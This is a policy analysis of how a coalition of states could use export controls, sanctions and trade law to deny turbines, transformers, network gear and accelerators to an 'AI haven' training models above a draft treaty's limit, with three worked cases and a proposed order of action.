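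Most owners of large turbines buy long service contracts from the maker that cover parts, inspections and often remote monitoring. According to Power Magazine, Siemens Energy's contracts now last an average of 17 years, and the company estimates that each gigawatt of turbines on order will bring in about €400 million of service revenue over its lifetime. At that rate, servicing the haven's 600 megawatts would cost about €240 million, a small sum compared with the cost of the data center. Siemens Energy's expansion also depends on this business, since most of the blades and vanes from its enlarged Florida factory will go to existing turbines.

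A new turbine might therefore run for about four years before the loss of its maker's support became serious. Suppose the haven has twelve turbines and needs ten at a time. Together they can run for 48 turbine-years (12 × 4) before all are due for major work, enough to power the site at full load for 4.8 years. If the haven bought a second set of hot-section parts for every turbine in advance and could install them, it could run the site for 9.6 years. It could also run the turbines cooler, which makes the blades last longer but reduces output. After that, it could take parts from some turbines to keep others running. The haven would probably want to replace its accelerators before it ran out of turbine blades.

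The example site would cross the draft treaty's limit in hours, so a refusal to service a haven's turbines would come far too late to prevent that. It would do more to weaken a haven that wanted to keep a large site running for a decade. A refusal could take effect sooner if the control software required the maker's codes to restart a turbine after a fault, although the Crimean plants show that capable engineers can sometimes manage without the maker.

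The age of the design also affects how much the haven depends on the maker. According to GE, American and European competition authorities made it sell a subsidiary that supplied parts and service for other companies' turbines when it bought most of the French company Alstom's power business in 2015. Ansaldo bought the subsidiary. An Ansaldo subsidiary also reconditions parts for the older E-class and F-class turbines at workshops in the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, according to Power Technology. For the newest and most efficient machines, few companies other than the maker can supply the blades. A haven that expected a cutoff would therefore do better with an older model, and a coalition would have to apply its rules to these independent workshops too.

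Aeroderivatives can be more vulnerable, because operators often send the whole engine away for overhaul. In June 2022 Gazprom cut gas flows through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to about 40% of capacity and blamed Canadian sanctions, which prevented the return of a compressor turbine that Siemens Energy had been repairing in Montreal. Germany called the explanation a pretext but asked Canada to release the turbine because it needed the gas. Canada granted an exemption in July to help its ally, but Gazprom then refused to accept the engine and cut flows further. A haven that exported energy to coalition members could expect its customers to press for similar exemptions.

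## The law on withholding ordinary commercial equipment

Companies can normally export ordinary goods unless a rule forbids the sale, so a government needs legal authority to withhold a transformer. Grid transformers and most industrial gas turbines are EAR99, so a seller could ship them to a typical haven without a license, as it could most network switches. Washington could change that in several ways, which differ in what officials must show, how fast officials can act and how much ordinary trade is disrupted.

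### Adding an item to the control list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the legal basis for the EAR, gives two policy reasons for restricting an export. The first is that the item might add significantly to another country's military potential. The second is that the restriction might be necessary to further US foreign policy significantly or to meet the country's declared international obligations. BIS cited both military potential and foreign policy when it added HBM to the list in 2024. A transformer would hardly meet the military test, but if the United States had joined an AI agreement that required members to deny equipment to havens, the agreement would be a declared international obligation.

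Officials can act quickly once they agree, but reaching agreement can take much longer. ECRA lets BIS issue a final rule without first asking for public comment, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes, and it exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review. BIS filed its November 2026 rule on data centers for public inspection on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday. The announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

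BIS can place goods that fit no existing entry in a temporary category called the 0Y521 series. The Defense and State Departments must agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. Exporters then need a license for every country except Canada. This requirement normally lasts one year unless BIS extends it. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that automatically analyzes satellite images.

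The weakness of a list entry is that it covers a product regardless of the buyer's purpose. Even if BIS limited the license requirement to the haven, hospitals and utilities there would still need licenses for transformers. ECRA also states that unilateral controls are generally less effective on goods that are widely available elsewhere, as transformers are.

### End-use rules

An end-use rule requires a license only if the seller knows that the buyer will use the item for a specified purpose. Under a rule aimed at AI data centers, a steel mill could still buy transformers freely. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the rule by not asking questions.

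BIS (2022) introduced the two most relevant examples, which cover supercomputers and chip factories. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second at 64-bit precision, or twice that at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, about half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. Reaching that speed takes roughly 3,000 H100s, whereas 1,000 could break the draft treaty's limit in twelve days.

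The supercomputer rule also covers few of the goods that a haven must buy separately. Under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, it applies to chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components in certain ECCNs. Those ECCNs do not include 5A991, which covers most switches, although the rule might cover a switch classified by its encryption features. The rule does not cover transformers or turbines. It also applies only if the destination is Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

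The rule for chip factories is much broader. It covers "any items subject to the EAR" that the seller knows will be used to develop or produce chips at an advanced factory in one of those places. Read literally, the wording includes an EAR99 transformer that powers the production line. BIS could use the same wording for a haven, replacing the chip factory with a data center that does work the agreement forbids. This would be the most direct way to restrict ordinary equipment without restricting it for the whole country.

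Officials normally presume that they will refuse these licenses, but under the existing text they decide case by case when a foreign product outside US control does the same job. BIS would have to leave out this exception. Otherwise almost every application for an American transformer would avoid the presumption, because Chinese, Indian and Turkish ones would nearly always qualify as substitutes.

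Once such a rule existed, BIS could also tell individual sellers that a particular shipment needs a license because of the risk of a restricted use. It can give this notice orally, quickly enough to stop a transformer on its way to a port, but must confirm it in writing within two working days. The notices can cover only end uses already in the rule, so BIS could not use the existing version against a haven outside the arms-embargo group.

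An end-use rule can also apply after delivery. Under the EAR, changing an item's end use within a foreign country counts as a "transfer" and may need a license even if the owner stays the same. The November 2026 rule applies this to accelerators already installed. According to National Law Review, a data center that later exceeds the rule's limit on computing power for Chinese and other restricted companies needs a license. The same principle could cover a haven that bought a transformer for a steel mill and then connected it to a data center.

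WilmerHale doubts that ECRA clearly extends as far as the November rule does. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have expanded its authority. That doubt concerns services, so it would apply less to a rule on moving a physical transformer. In practice, it would be hard to find the transformer and to punish an owner who has no business in the United States.

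### The Entity List

BIS can restrict exports by buyer rather than by product or use. The Entity List covers parties that BIS reasonably believes, based on specific facts, are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds parties by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. BIS chooses which items need a license for each party, and for many parties it requires one for everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods.

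BIS can add many companies to the Entity List quickly. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that BIS added 140 entities alongside the HBM controls, some of them in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. If BIS listed a haven's data center company, American sellers would need licenses to sell it even a pump. Listing the national electricity company would do much more harm, because it also buys equipment to supply homes, unless BIS limited the license requirement to large new transformers.

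However, a haven could register a new company under another name. BIS tried to limit this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that ownership shares are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed party and 20% by another is covered. The rule does not automatically cover a subsidiary if a listed company owns only 49% of it, even if that company appoints its directors, although sellers should regard the connection as a warning. An affiliate is also subject to any foreign direct product rule that applies to one of its owners, according to Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026).

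BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 for a year, then extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, so the rule was not in force in early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the suspension to a US-China trade truce, in which Beijing suspended restrictions on rare earth exports in return. A coalition that relied on the rule against a haven could lose it in an unrelated trade negotiation. Even in force, the rule would not cover all of a haven's state companies unless BIS had listed the ministry or holding company that owned them.

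### Equipment made outside the United States

These measures affect a Korean transformer or a Chinese switch only if the item is "subject to the EAR". A foreign product can become subject to the EAR by containing enough controlled American parts. Under the de minimis rule, the threshold is usually 25% of the product's value, or 10% if it is going to one of a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

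Suppose a Korean factory builds a $3.5 million transformer with $600,000 of American parts, or 17% of its value. These parts count toward the controlled share only if they would need a license to be shipped to the haven on their own. If they are EAR99 and the haven faces no special restrictions, the controlled share is zero. Even if BIS restricted those parts for the haven, 17% would be below the usual threshold, so BIS would also have to lower the threshold to 10% to cover the transformer.

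Foreign direct product rules, like the one BIS used for Korean HBM, can cover a product with no American parts. BIS writes each rule for a particular combination of items, destinations, users or uses. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes two rules that BIS added for chipmaking equipment, which can apply to a foreign machine because of a single chip inside it.

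If BIS extended this approach to data center equipment, it would cover Huawei's switches, nearly all transceivers, and turbines with electronic control systems, since all of these contain chips. A basic transformer is made of steel, copper and oil and needs no chips, so it might not be covered if the maker left out electronic monitoring equipment and let the buyer add its own.

BIS could issue such a rule as quickly as any other, but it would be hard to enforce against companies that depend little on American customers or parts, such as most Chinese transformer makers. ArentFox Schiff calls this use of US authority controversial. Allies may also resent it if they have not agreed to the policy.

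### Keys that unlock hardware

Since December 2, 2024, the EAR have treated a software key that gives access to hardware or software in the same way as the product it unlocks. A key for hardware is classified under the matching software entry, so a key for a device in ECCN 5A992 falls in 5D992. BIS called the provision a clarification and put it into effect the day it was announced, without the four weeks' notice it gave for HBM.

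The clause matters most when a government changes the rules after a sale. ArentFox Schiff explains that if hardware needed no export license at first but later does, any new or renewed key also needs one. Suppose a haven bought American switches in 2027 with a software license that it had to renew each year. If BIS restricted the switches for the haven in 2028, the maker would need permission to send the next key, even though the switches had already arrived.

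If the original sale had an export license, that license also covers the keys. Keys that only turn on dormant features in a working product are exempt, unless the new feature changes the product's classification. A haven could also avoid needing new keys by buying software licenses that never expire or by using open software. The clause on keys doesn't restrict an EAR99 turbine or an ordinary switch unless BIS first restricts the equipment or its buyer. Restart codes sent from Germany for a Siemens Energy turbine would be covered only if they were subject to the EAR.

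### Emergency powers after the 2026 Supreme Court ruling

The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), he must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then block or prohibit many kinds of transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. A sale to a haven's company would involve such an interest.

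On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on his power to "regulate" imports. The majority answered that a tariff is a tax, and that Congress grants the power to tax explicitly. It also noted that a power to tax exports would be unconstitutional. IEEPA's text supports export bans more clearly, because it expressly lets the president "prohibit" exportation.

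The ruling therefore has little effect on a ban on exporting equipment to one haven. Presidents also relied on IEEPA to keep the EAR in force from 2001 until Congress passed ECRA, because the previous export control statute had expired. A ban on exporting ordinary goods to most of the world would be legally riskier. Three of the justices in the majority also reasoned that the president needs clear authorization for powers of great economic importance, and opponents could use that reasoning to challenge a very broad ban.

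Restrictions on imports from a haven are less certain. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with several penalties, including import restrictions. Somin's *The President Doesn't Have Unlimited Power to Impose Import Bans* (2026) argues that most legal limits on tariffs also apply to import bans. The Supreme Court declined to define the full extent of the power over imports. The US trade court has since upheld the use of IEEPA to end a duty exemption for low-value parcels, a measure that was not itself a new tariff, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

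IEEPA's main attraction is speed, because a president can sign an order the same day. It also covers services and payments, whereas the EAR mainly cover goods, software and technology. An order could stop American engineers from maintaining a turbine or a bank from financing one. But the president must renew the emergency every year. The statute also exempts published information, so an order could not stop a haven from downloading a published AI model.

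### Sanctions by customs code

Governments have already banned exports of ordinary machinery to whole countries. They identified the banned goods by customs code rather than by technical description. Almost every trading country uses the same six-digit system for these codes, and the first two digits give the chapter. Chapter 84 contains machinery and chapter 85 electrical equipment, so together they cover almost everything in the example site.

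After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require export licenses for industrial goods listed by tariff code. In May 2023 it extended the requirement to everything in chapters 84 and 85 of the tariff schedule, which cover machinery and electrical equipment. The rule applies to exports to Russia and Belarus and includes EAR99 goods, the ordinary commercial items that are not on the Commerce Control List. BIS usually refuses the licenses, but it reviews applications case by case for some purposes, such as health and safety. It exempts partner countries from some of its foreign direct product rules because they have adopted similar controls. A coalition on AI could copy this arrangement.

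The EU's main sanctions on Russia are in Regulation 833/2014, whose annexes list banned goods. Annex VII covers electronics and other technology that could help Russia's military, and Annex XXIII covers goods that could strengthen its industry. The EU selects individual customs codes instead of entire chapters and has expanded the lists in successive sanctions packages. In February 2024, for example, it added transformers after finding small ones in drones.

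United Nations Security Council Resolution 2397, adopted unanimously in December 2017, orders every member state to stop supplying North Korea with industrial machinery under chapters 84 and 85 of the Harmonized System. A Council committee can grant exemptions case by case.

| Item | Customs heading | US rule for Russia and Belarus | EU Regulation 833/2014 | UN ban for North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
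| HBM | 8542 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Switches and most optical transceivers | 8517 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Grid transformers | 8504 | Covered | Covered since 2024, by code | Covered |
| Gas turbines | 8411 | Covered | Depends on the exact code and use | Covered |

Six-digit codes can also be more selective. Code 8504.23 covers only liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA, and 8411.82 only gas turbines above 5 megawatts. A coalition could restrict both without affecting the small transformers in shops and schools, though the restrictions would still affect the public grid. The code for network switches, 8517.62, also covers home Wi-Fi routers, so a rule for switches would need an additional limit on speed.

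Customs officers can apply Harmonized System (HS) codes more easily than ECCNs, but a code does not show where the goods will end up. The US, EU, Japan and UK drew up a short common list of high-priority goods to keep out of Russia after such goods kept turning up in Russian weapons. It includes the codes for memory chips and network switches, but not those for grid transformers or gas turbines. Since 2024, the EU has also required many exporters to ban resale to Russia in their contracts.

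### The other supplier governments

New EU sanctions require unanimous agreement among member governments, so one member with a turbine factory or friendly ties to the haven could block them. The EU's ordinary export rules, in Regulation 2021/821, cover unlisted goods mainly if they might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo, so they would not normally cover a transformer for a civilian data center. However, member states can add goods to national lists to protect public security or human rights, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for chipmaking machines.

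Germany could act fastest against a single sale. Its foreign trade law lets the economy ministry forbid a particular transaction to protect essential security interests or peaceful relations between nations. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. Switzerland, home of Hitachi Energy, is outside the EU. Its embargo law only allows it to join sanctions adopted by the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or its most important trading partners, so it could follow an EU ban but could not easily start one.

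Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licenses for exports to keep international peace and meet treaty obligations. The Cabinet can also act without a UN decision if it finds this necessary for Japan's peace and security, but it must ask parliament for approval within 20 days. Japan has banned all exports to North Korea since 2009. These powers would also let the government block the export of a Mitsubishi turbine.

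South Korea can require a "situational license" for exports of goods that are not on its strategic list. It has done this for exports to Russia and Belarus, identifying the goods by customs code. The number of items covered grew from 57 in 2022 to about 1,400 by late 2024. The same method would work for large transformers from HD Hyundai Electric. Seoul could also restrict HBM exports under its own law instead of relying on the American foreign direct product rule.

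China's Export Control Law of 2020 gives Beijing more freedom than most of these governments have. Beijing can control an unlisted item for up to two years, and it can forbid exports of controlled items to a named country, person or organization. The day after the United States announced the HBM controls in December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In October 2025 it announced its own version of a foreign direct product rule, covering some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, but it suspended the rule in the truce.

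Beijing can therefore legally withhold transceivers, transformers and switches from a haven. It can also resist a coalition that it has not joined by ordering Chinese companies not to obey foreign restrictions it considers unjustified. If Innolight refused to sell to the haven because of American restrictions, China could then penalize it, while the United States could penalize it for selling. The Export Control Law also allows reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls.

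### Trade law

World trade law limits all of these governments if the haven belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as most states do. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids bans and quotas on exports to another member. WTO judges applied it in 2014, ruling against China's rare earth quotas. Other articles require members to treat one another equally, so a ban aimed at one country usually breaks more than one rule.

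The shortage of transformers would not excuse the ban. GATT lets a member temporarily limit exports to relieve a critical shortage of essential goods at home, but a ban on exports to one haven would not save transformers for domestic use if every other country could still buy them. Another exception covers goods in short supply, but it requires that all members get a fair share.

A coalition would therefore rely on Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. These include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

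WTO panels have rejected that argument. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia, the panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. The government taking the measure must also explain its security interests in good faith, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine met the test. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminum and against US labeling rules for goods from Hong Kong because they found no sufficiently grave emergency in either case.

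The main question in a haven's case would be whether forbidden AI training counts as such an emergency. The coalition would have a good argument if the haven's model had already helped to attack another country's infrastructure. If the site had only trained a model above the draft treaty's limit, the case would be harder, because the coalition would have to persuade the panel that the training itself had caused a grave international crisis. The coalition could strengthen its case by stating the danger in the agreement before any dispute began, though the haven would not be bound by a treaty it had not signed. Controls tied to forbidden AI work would also look more plausible than a ban on every transformer, because they fit the stated danger more closely.

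A haven could win a WTO case and still gain little. The WTO's appeal court has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can appeal and leave the ruling without legal force, as the United States did after the 2022 rulings. Even with a binding judgment, the haven's main remedy would be to restrict its own trade with the losing country, which would matter only if the haven exported something important. Other members might use the ruling to argue that the coalition was abandoning its promises, and China could cite the coalition's own reasoning to justify withholding rare earths.

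### Does the coalition need the Security Council?

A binding UN Security Council resolution could remove most of the trade-law problem. GATT also exempts actions that members take under their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so the resolution would protect export bans without any argument about whether an emergency existed. It would also oblige suppliers outside the coalition, such as Türkiye and India, to stop selling, and would let Switzerland act without waiting for its trading partners.

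Before imposing sanctions, the Security Council must find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so any one of those five could block it to protect the haven. A veto can also weaken sanctions after they begin. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the North Korean sanctions, so the UN lost its main investigators even though the ban on machinery remained.

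States do not generally need the Council's permission to stop trading with another country. In 1986 the International Court of Justice did not find that a US trade embargo on Nicaragua violated the customary rule against intervention in another state's affairs, but it did find that the embargo broke a friendship and commerce treaty between the two countries. A coalition should therefore check each member's treaties with the haven before acting. In 2018 the same court ordered the United States, under a similar treaty with Iran, not to let its renewed sanctions impede exports of medicines, food and parts needed for the safety of civil aircraft. A haven with such a treaty could seek the same kind of order for hospital equipment and perhaps for transformers that supply hospitals.

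## Choosing and sequencing measures in three worked cases

A coalition with the legal power to refuse equipment still has to choose what to refuse. The table scores each input for the 100,000-accelerator site. A score of 2 means the condition favors the coalition, 1 means it weakens the measure, and 0 means it would probably defeat the measure. The scores are judgments, and someone who thought smuggling was easier would lower several of them.

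| Input | Suppliers, China outside | Suppliers, China inside | Substitutes and stocks | Diversion | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in complete racks | 1: Huawei sells slower ones but is short of them | 2: members make nearly all of them | 2: a haven would need many years to make its own | 1: smugglers have allegedly moved tens of thousands | 2: homes and hospitals don't need them |
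| HBM on its own | 1: Chinese makers are close to volume production | 2: members make all of it | 1: slower memory can do some of the work | 1: easy to hide, but scarce on the black market | 2: few ordinary buyers need it |
| Network switches | 0: Huawei could fill the order | 2: members design and make the fast chips | 1: older switches add about a tenth to the site's cost | 1: makers can trace new switches but not used ones | 1: a strict limit would affect banks and hospitals |
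| Optical transceivers | 1: China sells most of them but needs foreign parts | 2: members make nearly all of them | 1: copper cables can replace up to half | 1: easy to hide, but the site needs 800,000 | 1: telecom companies buy the same modules |
| Grid transformers | 0: some Chinese factories deliver within a year | 1: Türkiye, India, South Korea and Brazil must join too | 0: the haven can move its own in about six months | 1: hard to hide, but easy to order for a steel mill | 0: homes and hospitals would go short first |
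| Gas turbines | 1: three makers lead, but China builds smaller models | 1: Iran also builds them | 0: piston engines or existing power stations will do | 1: Russia moved four to Crimea | 1: a general refusal would delay public power stations |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single 0 can cancel out the other scores. Accelerators do best whether or not China joins. HBM also has no 0, but it matters only if the haven or its supplier makes accelerators. Switches become a usable lever once China joins, while transformers and turbines have at least one 0 in either case. For a site of about 1,000 accelerators, the scores for diversion would fall to 0 in most rows because the quantities are small. The scores will also change over time if, as Ansari expects, chip manufacturing becomes less concentrated.

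### Coalition membership

Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023), in *Brothers in Arms*, estimated how much coalition membership affected the losses from sanctions on Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014. Using a model of world trade in which buyers choose the cheapest supplier of each product, they raised the cost of the sanctioned trade and calculated each country's loss. Joint action increased Iran's loss by 20.2% and Russia's by 12%, compared with unilateral action. If China had joined, Iran's loss would have been nearly 75% larger still, and Russia's about 22% larger.

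These results depend on the model. Chowdhry and colleagues note that Mahlstein and colleagues, using a different model, found that China's participation would barely add to Russia's loss and would cost China and its partners much more. Both models also measure general economic loss, which is a poor guide to whether a haven could still buy 800,000 transceivers.

Small member states near the target tend to bear more than their share of the costs, according to Economic Policy's *The value of coalitions*, a summary of the study. Equalizing the losses would have taken payments between members of $4.9 billion in the Russian case and $2.9 billion in the Iranian one. The United States would have paid the largest share.

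A coalition also needs states that make none of the equipment but lie on the route to the haven. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times (Fortune, 2025). Malaysian customs seized AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in June 2026 but named neither the chipmaker nor the smuggling ring (The Next Web, 2026). Other members would need those names to close the route.

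Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which members share a list of controlled countries and an international authority in effect issues the licenses. They acknowledge that the arrangement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

### A rich gas exporter that buys complete racks

The first haven earns its money from natural gas and plans the 100,000-accelerator site. Its existing power stations can supply the site, so refusing it transformers or turbines would achieve little. It has ordered 1,389 racks but received none, so refusing to supply them would stop the project immediately.

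If China is inside the coalition, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea can block the usual supply of accelerators and China can block the main alternative, so the haven would have to smuggle them. The site's 16-bit speed equals that of about 400,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The haven would therefore need about 60% as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China. This comparison is rough because Epoch measures chips by their 8-bit speed, not their 16-bit speed.

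Smugglers could supply enough chips for a smaller site. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips.

Nvidia and its partners would lose an order worth $8.3 billion at the assumed price of $6 million per rack, though other customers would probably take the racks while supply is short. Gas buyers could lose more if the haven cut its exports in return. Boycotting the gas could also increase the coalition's own losses, as the joint embargo on Iranian oil and gas did for the sanctioning countries in Chowdhry and colleagues' model. South Korea and Japan would have been among the five largest recipients of compensation relative to the size of their economies. The coalition needs South Korea's memory chips, so it should keep buying the haven's gas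 at first.

If China stays outside the agreement, Huawei could supply part of the site. Suppose Beijing released 50,000 Ascend 910C accelerators, about 12% of the number Epoch expected Huawei to make in 2026. The site would have only a tenth of the planned arithmetic speed, but at peak speed it would still pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. The coalition's refusal to supply the site would therefore prevent a project at the frontier, but it would not keep the site under the limit. Tightening the HBM controls would reduce what Huawei could sell, but probably only after a year or more. The coalition would therefore need Beijing to hold back these sales even if China never signed.

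A late refusal would also fail to enforce the limit, no matter who had joined, because the haven could reach 10²⁴ operations in less than ten hours once 100 racks had arrived.

### A haven with a powerful supplier

The second haven is a poorer state that gets 20,000 accelerators and the optics to connect them from a large country outside the agreement. If China is outside, it is the obvious supplier. At the September 2026 price, 20,000 Ascend 910C chips would cost about $320 million. They would make up about 5% of Epoch's estimate of the year's output and could exceed the treaty limit in 18 hours.

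None of the measures in the table would stop this delivery. If tighter HBM controls cut Huawei's output by a tenth, Huawei would still make far more than 20,000 chips, and the shortage would fall on Chinese AI companies unless Beijing gave them priority over the haven. Huawei also has little to lose from defying the United States, which already restricts what the company can buy.

Optics would give the coalition more influence, because Innolight would probably stop supplying the haven within weeks if the United States and Japan threatened to cut off the company's parts. But at eight modules per accelerator, the haven would need only 160,000, or about 0.4% of a year's fast modules. A smaller Chinese company could assemble that many from parts already in stock, and Beijing might retaliate against American cloud companies. The coalition would probably do better to negotiate with Beijing over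 the delivery.

If China is in the coalition, the supplier would have to be another large country, which could pass on only what it had bought or stored. The coalition could refuse to sell it more accelerators until it stopped. The refusal would take effect as the supplier's spare stock ran out, which could take months or several years. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips have a working life of only a few years, so the supplier would be giving up machines it could not replace. Most of the harm would fall on the supplier's own companies and universities, and on coalition members that traded heavily with it. The coalition would need the support of the chipmaking states and also of the supplier's neighbors, because goods could enter through them.

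### A small operator with older chips

The third haven hosts a company with 1,000 H100s in an existing building on the public grid. The chips are already running and at peak speed could reach 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, so withholding new equipment would come too late.

Refusing spare parts would hardly help either. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year and the company could not replace any, 774 would still work after five years, and they would need about 15 days to reach the limit instead of 12.

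A coalition would first have to find the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Large sites have cooling towers or big chiller plants that are unusual for a building of their size. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt and can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

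The useful measures are therefore local. The host government could send inspectors or order the electricity company to disconnect the building, which would work the same day unless the operator had generators. The operator would bear the cost. A tip from an employee may be the best way to find the building, and the Scher draft would provide for asylum for whistleblowers and their families. If the host government refused to act, the coalition could block payments to the operator, but the training run would probably finish before this had any effect.

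China's membership matters here mainly because of its influence on the host government. If China were a member, the host would have fewer places to turn for trade and loans. Otherwise, China could also sell the operator replacement chips. Either way, it would not make sense for a neighbor to cut the country's electricity, because the building uses only about as much power as 500 homes.

### Early notice or surprise

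An early warning gives a haven that is still buying equipment time to build a stock, as Chinese companies did before the HBM controls. Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, found a similar pattern in trade data from 1960 to 2009. Imposed sanctions reduced trade between the two sides, but threatened sanctions increased it. He suggests that buyers and sellers may have been stockpiling.

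*Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of the opposite in Russia by comparing customs records for products that nine governments sanctioned at different times. After the first wave of sanctions in March and April 2022, imports of products that would later face sanctions fell many months before the rules took effect. Imports of some products that never faced sanctions fell too. Egorov and colleagues estimate that later sanctions and the threat of more reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion in 2022 and 2023, with two-thirds of the loss in goods that were only under threat.

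The sellers' circumstances may explain the difference. Samsung had HBM to spare and a date by which it had to stop shipping, while exporters to Russia faced an open-ended threat during a war. Neither study tests this explanation. Egorov and colleagues also found that goods began moving through friendly countries before the sanctions started, so some stockpiling can take place even as direct trade falls.

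A coalition that imposes a penalty without any warning gives up the chance that a threat alone would work, because a government can avoid a penalty only if it knows about it in advance. Afterwards, the coalition can bargain only by offering relief. Friendly governments must also explain losses that they had no time to prepare for.

A coalition can avoid part of this trade-off by requiring licenses on the day it gives the warning. Shipments would stop while the two sides talked, and officials could release them if the haven cooperated. Even a short period of open sales would be risky. The Scher draft gives a member suspected of a violation five days to explain itself, and at Samsung's late-2024 pace, five days would be long enough to ship all the HBM for the 100,000-accelerator site.

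### An order of action

For a haven that is still building, the sequence could run as follows.

1. Members prepare in private. They ask makers for the haven's open orders, estimate its stocks, draft matching rules and agree on what would end the measures.
2. Members warn the haven and begin requiring licenses on the same day. The rules cover accelerators, HBM, switches and transceivers for data centers. Sellers can supply spare parts only in exchange for failed ones, so that the haven can't build a reserve.
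3. If the haven has not admitted inspectors after about 30 days, members refuse the licenses. Anyone reselling to the haven risks losing its own supply.
4. If the site keeps running, makers end service and spares. This comes later because it works slowly, alarms other customers and costs the makers their view of the site. Parts for hospitals and the public grid stay available.
5. If equipment is still arriving or training continues, members freeze the assets of the people and companies responsible and deny them visas. They can also take the case to the UN Security Council. A general trade embargo would come last, if at all.

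Fishman's advice against tightening sanctions step by step applies mainly to goods that a haven can stockpile. The sequence therefore restricts all of those goods at once and saves for later the measures that a haven cannot stockpile against, such as limits on visits by engineers.

For the small operator with chips already running, the coalition should skip most of this and ask the host government for an immediate inspection.

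When the coalition issues its first warning, it should also publish its conditions for lifting the measures. The Scher draft requires this for sabotage and military action. A member that takes such action must name the activities it is targeting and commit to stop once its stated conditions are met. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the haven verifiably gives up or destroys its chip clusters, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed.

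The last condition would weaken trade measures, because one member could declare the threat over and resume sales. The coalition could instead require a joint decision to lift the refusal. It might restore service and spares once inspectors were inside the site and the accelerators were off, then allow new equipment after several months of clean inspections. Licenses that lasted only a few months would let it cut off supplies again if the haven expelled the inspectors.

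### Signs that the refusal is failing

Restricted trade usually shifts to other routes before it stops. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) simulates a North American ban on East Asian aluminum and predicts that the metal would be rerouted through southern Europe and neighboring North American countries. A coalition could use a similar simulation to list a haven's likely intermediaries, then record their normal imports before acting.

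A jump in a neighbor's imports would appear in the exporting countries' customs statistics, which a haven cannot alter. Taiwan's data show that Malaysia imported a record $2.74 billion of graphics processors in April 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). January's total was $1.12 billion, which Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports was 700% more than a year earlier. Both reports rely on the same social media post about the data.

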